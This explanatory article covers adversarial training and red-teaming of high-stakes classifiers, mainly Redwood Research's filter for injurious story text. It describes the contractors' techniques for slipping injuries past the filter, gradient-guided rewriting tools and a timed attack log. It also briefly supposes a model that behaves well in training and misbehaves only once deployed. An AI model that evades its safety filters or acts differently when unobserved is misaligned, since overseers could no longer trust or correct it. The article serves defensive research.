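# Finding failures in high-stakes classifiers before deployment: adversarial training and red-teaming

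## What a high-stakes classifier is and why ordinary testing misses its failures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Examples include spam filters and the part of a driving system that labels what the camera sees. Most classifiers of text and images are now neural networks, which learn to sort from examples that people have labelled, and all of them make some mistakes. Those mistakes are usually tolerable, but in some jobs one kind of mistake is so serious that a single instance matters. For example, a driving system might fail to register a person in the road, or a filter on a text generator might let through a passage it was meant to block. Researchers who work on such systems try to find these mistakes before deployment, mainly by attacking the classifier themselves, and then try to train the classifier not to make them. The methods grew out of computer vision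 research in the 2010s and were later applied to text.

### From a score to a decision

One example is a text filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, built to reject story continuations in which someone is newly hurt. Another is a hypothetical vision system for a car, which has to distinguish people and vehicles from everything else.

Both systems take numbers as input. An image is already a grid of pixel values, while text is first split into words and word fragments, each of which is converted to a list of numbers. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These intermediate results are the network's internal activations. The list of activations that represents a whole input at some layer is its embedding. Inputs that the network handles similarly tend to have embeddings that are close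 together, whether or not a person would see any similarity. The last layer produces the scores. The filter has one score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a higher predicted likelihood of injury, and the vision system has one such score for each class of object.

To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the system treats an item as harmful. The filter passes a continuation that scores 0.03 if the threshold is 0.5, and rejects it if the threshold is 0.01. Passing that continuation is a false negative, or miss, if a character breaks an arm in it, and rejecting it is a false positive if nobody gets hurt. For the car, the dangerous miss is scoring a person as empty road, and a false positive is braking for a shadow.

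Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and a classifier that rejects everything has no misses. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led Redwood's project, says this is why his team had to measure something besides misses.

A cautious threshold also helps only when the classifier is unsure. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that image classifiers often report high confidence when they make obvious errors. One of their examples was a car's vision system that reports with high confidence that nobody is ahead when somebody is. No usable threshold catches a dangerous input that the classifier scores close to zero.

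### High-stakes reliability

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal in such settings as avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing the ordinary task well. This requires a measure of average performance on the intended task and a definition of catastrophic failure. Redwood measured average performance by having human raters compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered stories, and counted any injurious sentence that the classifier labelled safe as a catastrophe. In their conference slides, Ziegler and colleagues contrast high-stakes settings with low-stakes ones, where no single action is catastrophic and a good average is enough.

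The team used fictional injuries, which harm nobody, as a stand-in for real catastrophes. They wanted something that people without special training could recognise and that a fairly small model could learn to detect.

The definition also assumes an overseer, meaning some process (usually people) that can safely tell whether any new example is a catastrophe but costs too much to consult on every case once the system is in use. Ziegler and colleagues write that paid labellers might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in deployment. The classifier is a cheaper substitute for a judgement that people could make if there were enough of them.

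This assumption is nearly true for broken arms in fan fiction, though labellers disagreed about some cases. It may well be false for decisions whose consequences take years to show. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler treats judging such decisions as a separate problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, and his project sets it aside. He is concerned here with failures that could remain even with a perfect overseer, because a system can satisfy the overseer on every example the overseer checks and still fail on one it never sees.

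Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. Ziegler's team wanted as many nines as possible on ordinary inputs, and wanted the classifier to hold up under attack as well. He contrasts this aim with academic work on attacks against image classifiers, where a typical score at the time was something like 50% correct under attack.

### How a failure escapes the test set

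Developers usually test a classifier by setting aside some labelled examples before training, running the finished classifier on them and counting the errors. These examples are normally in-distribution, meaning that they are drawn in the same way as the data developers expect the system to meet in ordinary use. The result is a fair estimate of the average error rate under those conditions, but the test can still miss a catastrophic failure, for either of two reasons.

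The failure may lie outside the test distribution. For example, developers may test a car on summer footage from one city, but the car later has to drive in snow. Or they may test a filter on ordinary fan fiction, but a user rewords a passage repeatedly until it gets through. Failures may be common under the new conditions, and the original test score doesn't measure them.

Testing can also miss a failure that lies inside the test distribution but is too rare to appear in the sample. If a classifier fails on one in ten million ordinary inputs, a test set of 100,000 has a 99% chance of containing no failures, while a deployment of 300 million inputs from the same distribution will produce about thirty.

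The AXRP transcript quotes an extreme example from the Redwood paper, a model that misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. The hash is a random-looking string of bits that a standard formula computes from the text. The paper describes such inputs as too rare for brute-force search to find but common enough to turn up in a large deployment. That seems to overstate how common they are, since 80 leading zeros come up by chance about once in 10²⁴ inputs. The example works with 30 zeros, which come up about once in a billion inputs.

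Ziegler loosely links the two escape routes to a worry about future AI systems. A model with its own aims might behave well throughout training and wait to misbehave until it found an unmistakable sign that it was in deployment. If it could find no such sign, it might misbehave at random, so rarely that testing would probably not catch it.

Waiting for more capable models is a poor plan because they may keep making these mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, notes that safety researchers had often assumed these failures would disappear as models improved. It points to game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which are superhuman at their games but still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. From this, the paper concludes only that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance.

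### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If random sampling will not turn up the failures, someone has to go looking for them. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has found or built so that the classifier gets it wrong. The early research concerned images, and changes to them so slight that people do not notice. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published a quick way of computing such changes, the fast gradient sign method, and used the results as training data. Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

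$$\min_{\theta}\; \underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\;\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\,\Big]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $x$ is an input, say a photograph as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make.
- $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters of the network.
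- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer for the changed input $x+\delta$ gets further from $y$.
- $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}$ picks out the worst loss that the attacker can cause by altering this one photograph within the rules.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ averages that worst loss over inputs and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$.
- $\min_{\theta}$ is training: adjust the parameters until the average is as small as possible.

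Ordinary training is the same formula without the attacker, with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

Mądry and colleagues let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every change that moves each pixel by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. A picture of a bus still shows a bus after such a change, so the label $y$ still applies to the altered image. A computer can therefore run the whole procedure without anyone checking the images.

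Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. It works out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss, and moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry. Mądry and colleagues instead took many smaller steps and pulled the image back inside the allowed set after each one, a procedure called projected gradient descent. For a handful of images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points each, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better,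 though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Training against this attack gave record results in 2017. Under the strongest attacks they tried, the trained networks correctly classified over 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

The formula falls short for high-stakes use in two ways. It covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and as Brown and colleagues observe, a defence against small changes to pixels does not protect against small rotations of the whole picture. Less obviously, it takes the worst change to each photograph but still averages the loss across photographs, so an image that $\mathcal{D}$ yields once in ten million draws adds almost nothing to the average unless the loss on it is enormous.

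### When the attacker may submit anything

Someone who wants to get an injury past a filter need not start from an existing sentence and alter a few letters. They can write a new one. Brown and colleagues accordingly dropped the set of allowed changes and considered unrestricted adversarial examples, where any input at all will do if the classifier gets it wrong. One could write the corresponding goal as

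$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\; L\big(\theta,\, x,\, y(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all inputs with a clear correct answer and $y(x)$ is the label that a careful judge would give to $x$. The average over the data has gone. So has the ready-made label, and that is the expensive part, because a fresh sentence or photograph has no label until someone judges it.

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers had full access to each model and could submit any picture, but an attack counted only if the model confidently gave the wrong answer on a picture that every human judge agreed was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. A model could abstain when unsure. To rule out models that abstain on everything, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean images. The main prize was for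 the first defence to survive 90 days.

The rule that judges must be unanimous keeps the contest clear by excluding ambiguous pictures. A deployed filter, however, will receive some borderline text. Ziegler and colleagues kept ambiguous passages in their training data and counted every passage that a labeller had marked "Unsure" as injurious, to make the classifier conservative.

The researchers could have picked a task in which a computer program recognises failures, and the search would have taken far less work. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler says that this invites a kind of cheating, because researchers may consult an automatic checker far more often than they could consult the real overseer, and so develop methods that would not carry over to work with that overseer.

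### Searching for failures and training on them

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the bird-and-bicycle proposal, had already described a broad model of catastrophic failure in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). There he considered using a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to expose a system's failures during training, but he saw serious problems with the idea and did not expect it to work on its own. By January 2019, the date Ziegler and colleagues give for his essay on worst-case guarantees, he had made adversarial training part of a larger programme. An adversary searches for inputs on which the system would fail catastrophically, and training then corrects the failures it finds. The hope is that once a strong adversary finds no more failures, none remain. Christiano himself raised the main objection, that a deployed system will meet many more inputs than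 any training procedure can try, so some failures will probably first appear in deployment. He mostly suggested ways to help the adversary, such as letting it examine the network's internal workings. He later proposed the project that became Redwood's injury filter.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and search for inputs on which the classifier fails. Adversarial training adds those inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data and retrains the classifier. A company can red-team a system without retraining it, perhaps to decide whether to deploy it. Retraining produces a new classifier with failures of its own, so the attackers have to start again. Ziegler and colleagues say the approach requires attacks that sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs. Nobody knows how to check this coverage when inputs are unrestricted.

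This makes an unsuccessful red team hard to interpret. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating the red team as a random process $D$ that produces inputs, and asking for the probability

$$\mathbb{P}_{D}\big(C(M(x))\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is what the model does with input $x$, $C$ indicates whether that behaviour is catastrophic, and $D$ is the distribution of inputs that attackers produce, not of ordinary data. The probability can be above zero even when no search so far has found a failure. To compare two systems that both survived red-teaming, a developer would have to estimate it without any examples of failure.

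Redwood's team did not attempt that, because they doubted that the techniques of the time could prevent every catastrophic failure and knew that very low failure rates are hard to measure. Instead, they measured how often the classifier misses on inputs that attackers have built to fool it, and how hard it is for an attacker to find a new miss, measured in minutes of a contractor's time.

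## How people and software tools searched for misses in an injury filter

Redwood's story-writing system has two parts, a generator and an injury filter. The generator takes a prompt of three sentences from a story and writes a fourth, called the completion. The filter then scores the prompt and completion together, which Ziegler and colleagues call a snippet. If the score is above the threshold, the system discards the completion and the generator writes another. After 100 rejected completions, the system outputs nothing.

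The team made the generator from GPT-Neo-2.7B, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, by training it further on fan fiction. They made the filter from DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters. Only the filter was attacked and trained on the attacks.

Attackers could write any prompt and any completion, including text that the generator would almost never produce. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler says that limiting contractors to plausible generator output would have confused them and produced less data. He also didn't want to assume that the generator was harmless, because he worries about a future model that looks for text its own filter will pass.

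### What counted as an injury

A completion fails if it introduces a physical injury to any character. Injuries already in the prompt don't count. In one test snippet, a boy has accidentally cut himself in the prompt, and in the completion the cut didn't hurt and practice went on. The labellers called this harmless, but all four versions of the filter that the team later compared flagged it.

A completion can count as injurious even if it doesn't describe the injury or the injury happens outside the scene. Redwood's researchers counted a completion as technically injurious if it revealed that somebody had died in the past. In another snippet, a character promises to text something about the weather if he wounds his target. The completion is a text message forecasting snow, and the labellers marked it as injurious.

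Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the contractors, says in an undated account of the project that the rules set a minimum severity. It says the questions that came up included whether a hard shove is violent and whether a zombie is a living person.

Ziegler later called the definition expansive. He thought the breadth made sense for training, but in testing it made the filter's task very difficult because much of the text was borderline. He would have preferred a narrow definition of the real catastrophe and a wider one for training, with the gap between them as a safety margin.

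### The stories and their labels

The prompts came from an archive of about 300 GB of fanfiction.net stories. Injuries are rare in ordinary passages, so the team favoured passages more likely to lead to one. Of the 166,210 snippets in the first training set, 10% were injurious, compared with 2.4% in the later test set of ordinary snippets.

Even at 10%, there are nine harmless snippets for every injurious one, so a network can do well on average by tending to predict "harmless". The team therefore oversampled the injurious snippets, repeating each one up to five times in the training data. A preliminary experiment suggested that this helped, but the effect was not statistically significant.

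The generator's training data was also accidentally skewed toward stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. They made up most of the data because the archive's files were in alphabetical order and the team used only the first part. Ziegler concedes that the tests on ordinary text may therefore cover a narrow range of injuries.

Labellers saw one snippet at a time and answered "Yes", "Unsure" or "No" to whether the completion contained an injury. The team didn't tell them where a snippet came from. More than 100 people took part, but 25 supplied over 95% of the labels. Each had to match the staff's answers on ten snippets to qualify.

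Most training snippets (89%) got a single label. When a snippet's labels conflicted, a staff member's label was used if there was one, and otherwise the most common label. Ties went to the label that rated the snippet as more injurious. Each test snippet got two labels, and a more trusted auditor settled any disagreement.

The two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets and on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. The first figure makes them look more consistent than they were, because most ordinary snippets contain nothing to disagree about. They disagreed on 391 snippets in a test set with about 2,450 injurious ones, or roughly one disagreement for every six injurious snippets. So even on ordinary snippets, the human judgement that the filter was meant to imitate was somewhat inconsistent about what counted as injurious.

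### Contractors writing unaided

For the first round of attacks, the team built a web page where contractors could type a prompt and a completion and see the filter's score. Because they saw a score and not just a pass or a rejection, they could tell whether a change had brought them closer to fooling the filter. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. Labellers then judged the snippet.

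Partway through, the team retrained the filter on some of the examples collected so far and had the contractors attack the new version. The team wanted more varied examples from the contractors, since they could no longer get a score below 0.05 with tricks the filter had learned to catch.

Surge AI says the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning, and patience. Their first ideas, including euphemisms, simple abstractions and double negatives, failed. One strategy that worked was to describe what would cause an injury and then say only that the cause had occurred. For example, a character has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and in the next sentence the timer runs out. Another was metaphor, such as a man looking down at "wine-colored wetness" leaving his body. Surge AI's account is partly an advertisement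 and gives no success rates for these strategies, but both examples resemble the snippets that Ziegler and colleagues published, in that the reader has to infer an injury that no single word names.

This round produced 1,492 training examples. The labellers marked only 46% of them as injurious, though the writers had believed that all of them were. Some of the gap is probably ordinary disagreement. But a writer who keeps softening an injury to lower the score may also end up removing it, and will be slower to notice than someone reading the passage for the first time.

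### Paraphrases from GPT-3

People take a long time to write a good attack but can check one quickly. In the second round, the team therefore used GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, to write new versions of each of the contractors' snippets.

GPT-3 was instructed to write paraphrases with new names and details but the same key events and number of sentences. The instructions emphasized the last sentence most, where the paraphrase had to keep any implication of injury. A few examples followed. In one, a man leaps from the water and drives a machete into another man's back. In the paraphrase, the attacker jumps over a fence and stabs his victim in the side.

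The filter then classified every paraphrase, and the team threw away those it rejected, since these could not be misses. They kept sampling until each original had 5 to 10 paraphrases that the filter accepted. Ziegler and colleagues don't give the cut-off score for this round. Labellers checked the accepted paraphrases, and the team trained a new filter on everything gathered so far.

The round added 12,514 training examples, about eight for each snippet from the contractors. Only 21% were injurious, less than half the rate among the originals. The selection step probably explains much of the drop. It kept passages that the filter accepted, including those it accepted correctly because GPT-3 had accidentally removed the injury.

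Ziegler and colleagues anticipate the complaint that using GPT-3 is cheating, because a method for making the most capable models safe can't rely on help from a more capable one. They answer that people still had to relabel the paraphrases, so GPT-3 saved writing time but didn't determine which ones involved injuries. The low injury rate supports their point about the labels, but GPT-3's greater fluency may still have led to phrasings that a smaller model would not have found.

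### Contractors writing with software tools

Other researchers had already used people to write attacks on text classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues say their approach most resembles that of Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), who collected attacks from people to strengthen a classifier of offensive speech. People also wrote examples to fool models for Adversarial NLI (2019), a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and for the benchmarks of the Dynabench project (2021). Most of this work used tasks so hard for the models of the time that people could easily fool them without help. Redwood's contractors began to struggle to fool the classifier after the first rounds of training, so the team built software to help them. Part of this software had a precedent in work by Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), who showed question writers which words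 mattered most to a model.

In the third round, the software gave contractors an existing violent snippet instead of having them write one from scratch. They had to rewrite it until the filter's score fell below 0.05, while keeping the injury. They could type freely or use two tools.

One tool highlighted the words that mattered most to the score. Each word or word fragment that the network takes in is called a token, and the list of numbers that stands for it is the token's embedding. If $f(x)$ is the filter's score for snippet $x$ and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the tool computed

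$$s_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} f(x) \big\rVert$$

The tool calculated the size of the gradient for each token, which is how steeply the score changes when the numbers representing that token change slightly. It highlighted the tokens with the highest values in yellow. Attacks on images can follow such a gradient directly, but attacks on text can't, because a word like "sword" can't be changed by a small amount to make another word. The gradient could therefore help contractors choose which tokens to change, but not what to replace them with.

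The other tool suggested replacements for any token that a contractor clicked on. They came from a second language model, DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, a masked language model trained to fill in blanks, so they tend to fit the surrounding sentence. The tool then ranked the candidates by the filter's score for the snippet with each one in place, lowest first. Clicking between two tokens gave a similar list of words to insert. In the example screen that Ziegler and colleagues published, a menu for "sword" includes katana, axe, scythe and machete.

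Neither tool could check whether the passage still contained an injury. A replacement could lower the score either by exploiting a flaw in the filter or by removing the injury, and the contractor had to determine which had happened.

The tools also handled only one token at a time, so they could miss a pair of changes that worked only together. Contractors made up for this by going over a passage repeatedly. Redwood Research says in its September 2022 post *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it never measured how much each tool contributed on its own.

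### One rewrite from start to finish

Ziegler and colleagues published the log of one attack on a version of the filter that had already been trained on the contractors' unaided examples. In the starting snippet, a man looks through binoculars, loses sight of a woman behind some rubble and shouts that there may be a survivor. In the completion, the narrator expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in one building. The filter scored this 0.67.

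| Time | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Starting snippet | 0.67 |
| 3:35 | Suggested words near the start of the prompt, then repairs by hand | 0.27 |
| 3:42 | Many suggested replacements in prompt and completion | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | New clause added to the completion by hand | 0.11 |
| 3:46 | Suggested replacements and insertions late in the completion | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | End of the completion rewritten by hand | 0.072 |
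| 3:48 | More suggested replacements there | 0.0034 |
| 3:49 | Clumsy phrase tidied by hand | 0.0026 |
| 3:50 | Completion lengthened, by hand and with the tool; submitted | 0.002 |

By the end, a rifle scope had replaced the binoculars, and overgrowth the rubble. At 3:49 the completion still included the bodies, now described as "mummified" and "rotting", but the sentence continued with a lone wanderer who had smuggled somebody towards the border.

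As the table shows, each series of words suggested by the tool lowered the score sharply. The suggestions also damaged the prose, so the attacker edited the text by hand until it made sense again, which twice raised the score, and then went back to the suggestions. The whole attack took 23 minutes.

The attacker could have stopped at 3:46, when the score was already far below the 0.05 required for training examples. They may have kept going because Redwood told its contractors to push scores as low as possible. Or this may have been one of the later test attacks, which had to score below about 0.002, the much stricter threshold the team had chosen for the finished filter.

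The final text is also so strange that few fan fiction writers would produce it, though a reader can still tell that people have died. A filter trained on such examples could learn to catch disguised injuries, or it could learn to flag odd wording.

### Who judged the rewrites, and what the filter learned from them

Contractors other than the writer judged whether each rewrite was injurious. At the beginning of the round, they answered "Yes" for 40% of the submissions, "Unsure" for 30% and "No" for 30%. In response, the team showed the writers how labellers had judged some of their work, and by the end of the round the figures were 70%, 20% and 10%. Many of the "Yes" snippets were still borderline. In its later post, Redwood Research blames its instructions, because writers who have to minimise the score while keeping an injury will tend to choose the slightest injury that counts.

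The team retrained the filter only once during this round and collected the remaining rewrites against the new version. Redwood Research later considered this a mistake, because many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and frequent retraining would have forced them to look for others. Ziegler also says that the contractors shared a handful of strategies and that there are almost certainly others they never tried. Starting from existing violent snippets may have narrowed the search further, though it kept the rewrites closer to the text the filter would normally process.

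The training data from all the rounds looked like this. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Source | Training snippets | Labelled injurious | Injurious snippets, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 166,210 | 10% | 17,000 |
| Unaided writing | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

The paraphrases were by far the largest adversarial set, but the tool-assisted rewrites contained more injuries. The team also kept the harmless snippets. A snippet that a writer thought described an injury, but the labellers did not, helps the network learn to distinguish injurious text from harmless text.

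To compare the rounds fairly, the team trained four versions of the filter. The first used only snippets from the stories, and each later version added the next round's adversarial examples. The team removed a random story snippet for each adversarial one they added, so every version trained on 166,210 snippets. Adversarial examples made up about 11% of the last version's training data.

The team worried that such a small share would have little influence, so they tried including the human-written attacks three to five times, which made almost no difference. They also tried changing the loss. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, an injurious snippet with score $p$ has a loss of $-\ln p$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 1 therefore lowers the loss by $\ln 2$, the same amount as raising it from 0.01 to 0.02. If the threshold is 0.02, the second change makes the filter catch a snippet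 it would have missed, while the first changes nothing because the filter was already rejecting the snippet. The team wrote several loss functions that put more weight on the threshold, but the resulting filters behaved much like the others. Ziegler and colleagues did not collect rigorous data on either idea.

### Why a language model failed as the attacker

All three rounds needed people to write or check passages. The team also tried to automate the search. Ziegler says in the AXRP interview that they tested a number of published automatic attacks on text classifiers, which alter a passage until its score drops. Many were not very good, and for all of them, no program could confirm that the altered passage still contained an injury.

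They then tried to get a language model to write the attacks. This requires a reward, a number that measures how well the model has done. The natural reward would be high for injurious text that the filter passes, but the team could compute only whether the filter passed a text, not whether the text was injurious. Instead, they trained two classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, on somewhat different data and rewarded the model for text that the two scored very differently. They tried two methods of steering the model towards this reward: PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and FUDGE, which uses a second model's predictions to guide the choice of words.

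If $f_1$ scores a passage near 1 and $f_2$ scores it near 0, either the passage describes an injury that $f_2$ missed or $f_1$ flagged harmless text by mistake. The reward is the same in both cases, and the model often found passages that $f_1$ had wrongly flagged, which are useless to someone looking for misses. The model's output also became repetitive, a common problem called mode collapse, in which a model finds something that earns reward and keeps producing variations of it.

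Disagreement between classifiers worked better when people stayed involved. Ziegler mentions that the team once had labellers judge the snippets on which a group of classifiers disagreed, and that each label was more useful than with random selection. A mistaken flag matters little here, because the labeller marks the snippet harmless and moves on.

Ziegler and colleagues also give a general reason to doubt that a language model could find the filter's misses. If a model could reliably write injurious text that the best available classifier lets through, it would have to contain information about injuries that the classifier lacks. There would then be some way to extract that information and use it to build a better classifier, so the first classifier would not have been the best available.

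The argument is sound about where the process should end, but it proves less about the search before then. A model that has learned only the trick with the expired timer could write a thousand misses and still be no use for judging injuries in general. Labelling its output and retraining the filter on it would fix that weakness, and the model's attacks would then fail, as adversarial training intends. The argument implies that such an attacker eventually runs out of misses, but it is still useful until it does.

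An attacker also doesn't have to be reliable if people check its output. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this objection with Ziegler, pointing out that each human label adds information that neither model had. Ziegler agreed that the argument was "a little bit overstated" and that a trained attacker might be a good way to choose which examples to show people. The paraphrasing round partly demonstrates this. GPT-3 was wrong about four times in five, yet 21% of the paraphrases that passed the filter were injurious. Among ordinary snippets, at most 2.4% can be misses, because only 2.4% contain an injury.

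Another gap in the argument is that the attacker may have information the filter can never use. An attacker that starts from a passage known to be injurious only has to judge whether its edits preserve the meaning. The filter can't make that comparison because it receives only the edited passage, so a model that is good at spotting faithful paraphrases would not automatically be a good injury filter. Somebody would still have to check that the edits preserved the meaning, and Ziegler's experience with the published attacks suggests that they often don't.

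Ziegler still defends the narrower claim that an attacker built from the same base model as the classifier, or from one with roughly the same knowledge, should not be able to produce misses reliably without a lot of new data. Redwood's experiment doesn't test this claim. It gave the attacker the same reward for misses and mistaken flags, so the attacker would probably have failed whatever it knew about injuries.

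## Setting the threshold and measuring a very low failure rate

The injury filter's final threshold is about 0.002, so it rejects a completion even when the predicted chance of injury is only about 1 in 500. Redwood's team measured how much filtering reduced the quality of the stories to find out how strict the filter could be.

### How low the threshold could go

Ziegler and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of completions for the same prompt, both from the unfiltered generator, and pick the better one or call a tie. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The team could reuse these ratings for any classifier at any threshold by keeping only the completions that the classifier would have accepted and calculating the share of comparisons they won. Suppose five of a prompt's eight completions pass, and those five had two wins, two ties and a loss. The prompt scores 3 out of 5, or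 60%. A prompt with no passing completion scores zero. The average over all prompts estimates how often a rater would prefer the filtered story to an unfiltered one, and 50% means that filtering does not reduce quality by this measure.

The team collected between four and 100 pairs per prompt, with more for prompts that rarely lead to a completion that passes.

They then chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate stayed above 48%, which was between 0.174% and 0.208% for the four classifiers. As a check, raters compared one filtered completion with one unfiltered completion for each of 5,000 prompts. They preferred the filtered text 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. These figures may slightly understate the loss of quality, because every tie pulls them towards 50%. A small average loss could also come from a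 severe loss on a few prompts, such as battle scenes, and none on the rest.

An appendix to the same paper also ties these thresholds to a KL divergence of 0.5 between filtered and unfiltered output. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The team trained 25 versions of each classifier, with different learning rates and random seeds, and kept the one with the fewest misses at the threshold that gave this divergence. For a filter that only discards completions, the KL divergence on one prompt is $-\ln a$, where $a$ is the share accepted, so 0.5 corresponds to accepting about 61%.

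### Why strictness cost so little here

At these thresholds every classifier wrongly flags about a quarter of harmless snippets. That rate would be too high for most products, but it works for a story generator because most story openings have plenty of harmless continuations. The generator can write another sentence, and the reader never sees the rejected ones. The main drawback is the extra computing time, since the system throws away 50–60% of the completions it proposes. That share is well above a quarter because prompts with few acceptable completions need many attempts, and so account for a large part of everything the generator writes.

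A car has to respond to the scene in front of it, so if its vision system flagged a quarter of harmless scenes, the car would brake for every flagged scene. A filter on a question-answering system could run into a similar problem. If the only correct answer to a medical question describes a wound, generating more answers won't produce a good one that passes the filter. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to its strict thresholds, but leave open whether open-ended generation in general would allow such thresholds.

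### Two or three misses in 100,000 snippets

The test on ordinary text used 100,033 new snippets, which the team did not select for violence. Labellers marked 2,447 of them as injurious.

| Classifier's training data | Threshold | Preference for filtered text | Harmless snippets flagged | Misses among 2,447 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 0.174% | 49.3% | 25.5% | 2 |
| + unaided writing | 0.208% | 49.6% | 27.0% | 3 |
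| + paraphrases | 0.174% | 49.2% | 27.8% | 2 |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 0.18% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 2 |

Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 0.30%. For three misses, the interval is about 0.03% to 0.36%. The test is therefore too small to distinguish the four classifiers. Comparing them snippet by snippet doesn't help either, because the first and last classifiers share one miss and each has one that the other caught. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the miss rate, the team would have needed roughly 2.3 million ordinary snippets.

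The misses are also debatable. Only four are distinct, and when Redwood's researchers reread them, they called just one clearly injurious. In that one, someone in the prompt reflects that they won't die forgotten, and the completion adds "Not like Alex." The final classifier caught that snippet but let through a remark that a character "didn't look so good" at the last meeting, which could mean an injury or a hangover. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, test labellers had no "Unsure" option, so they had to label borderline cases like this as either injurious or not.

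Errors in the other direction, where labellers overlooked an injury in a snippet the classifier passed, would not show up. Each classifier passed more than 70,000 snippets that the labellers considered harmless. If the labellers had overlooked an injury in one in 10,000 of those, the test set would contain about seven additional misses, more than the number counted.

The team got somewhat better evidence by comparing the classifiers at 20 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1. Looser thresholds let more injuries through, so there were more misses to compare. Even at those thresholds, the classifiers trained on attacks did not do noticeably worse than the one trained only on stories, although attacks had replaced some of their ordinary training data.

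### What a clean test can establish

A test with no failures still leaves room for some. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A sample of 100,000 outputs with no failures rules out failure rates above about 3 in 100,000. To lower that limit to one in a million, a developer needs about three million outputs with no failures. If one output fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total. People have to judge all of these outputs.

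The required sample size also depends on the rate's denominator. Three million outputs would bound the share of all outputs that are failures. To show that the classifier misses fewer than one in a million *injurious* snippets, the team would need three million injurious snippets. Since these make up 2.4% of ordinary text, the team would have to collect more than 120 million snippets. All of these bounds hold only for text drawn in the same way as the test set.

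### The failure rate of the filtered generator

Anyone deploying the whole system will want to know what fraction of the sentences it outputs contain a new injury. Dividing the misses by the number of accepted snippets in the test set gives too low an estimate if misses are more common on prompts whose completions the filter usually rejects. The test set has only one completion per prompt, so these prompts rarely appear among the accepted snippets. In deployment, the generator tries up to 100 times per prompt, so these prompts usually end up with an output.

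To correct this, let $g(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the generator writes completion $y$ for prompt $x$. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts the completion and 0 otherwise, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the completion is injurious and 0 otherwise. The prompt's acceptance probability is

$$a(x)=\sum_y g(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)$$

If the generator keeps trying until something passes, it outputs $y$ with probability $g(y\mid x)A(x,y)/a(x)$. Averaged over prompts, the failure rate is

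$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \frac{g(y\mid x)A(x,y)}{a(x)}\,c(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim g}\left[\frac{A(x,y)\,c(x,y)}{a(x)}\right]$$

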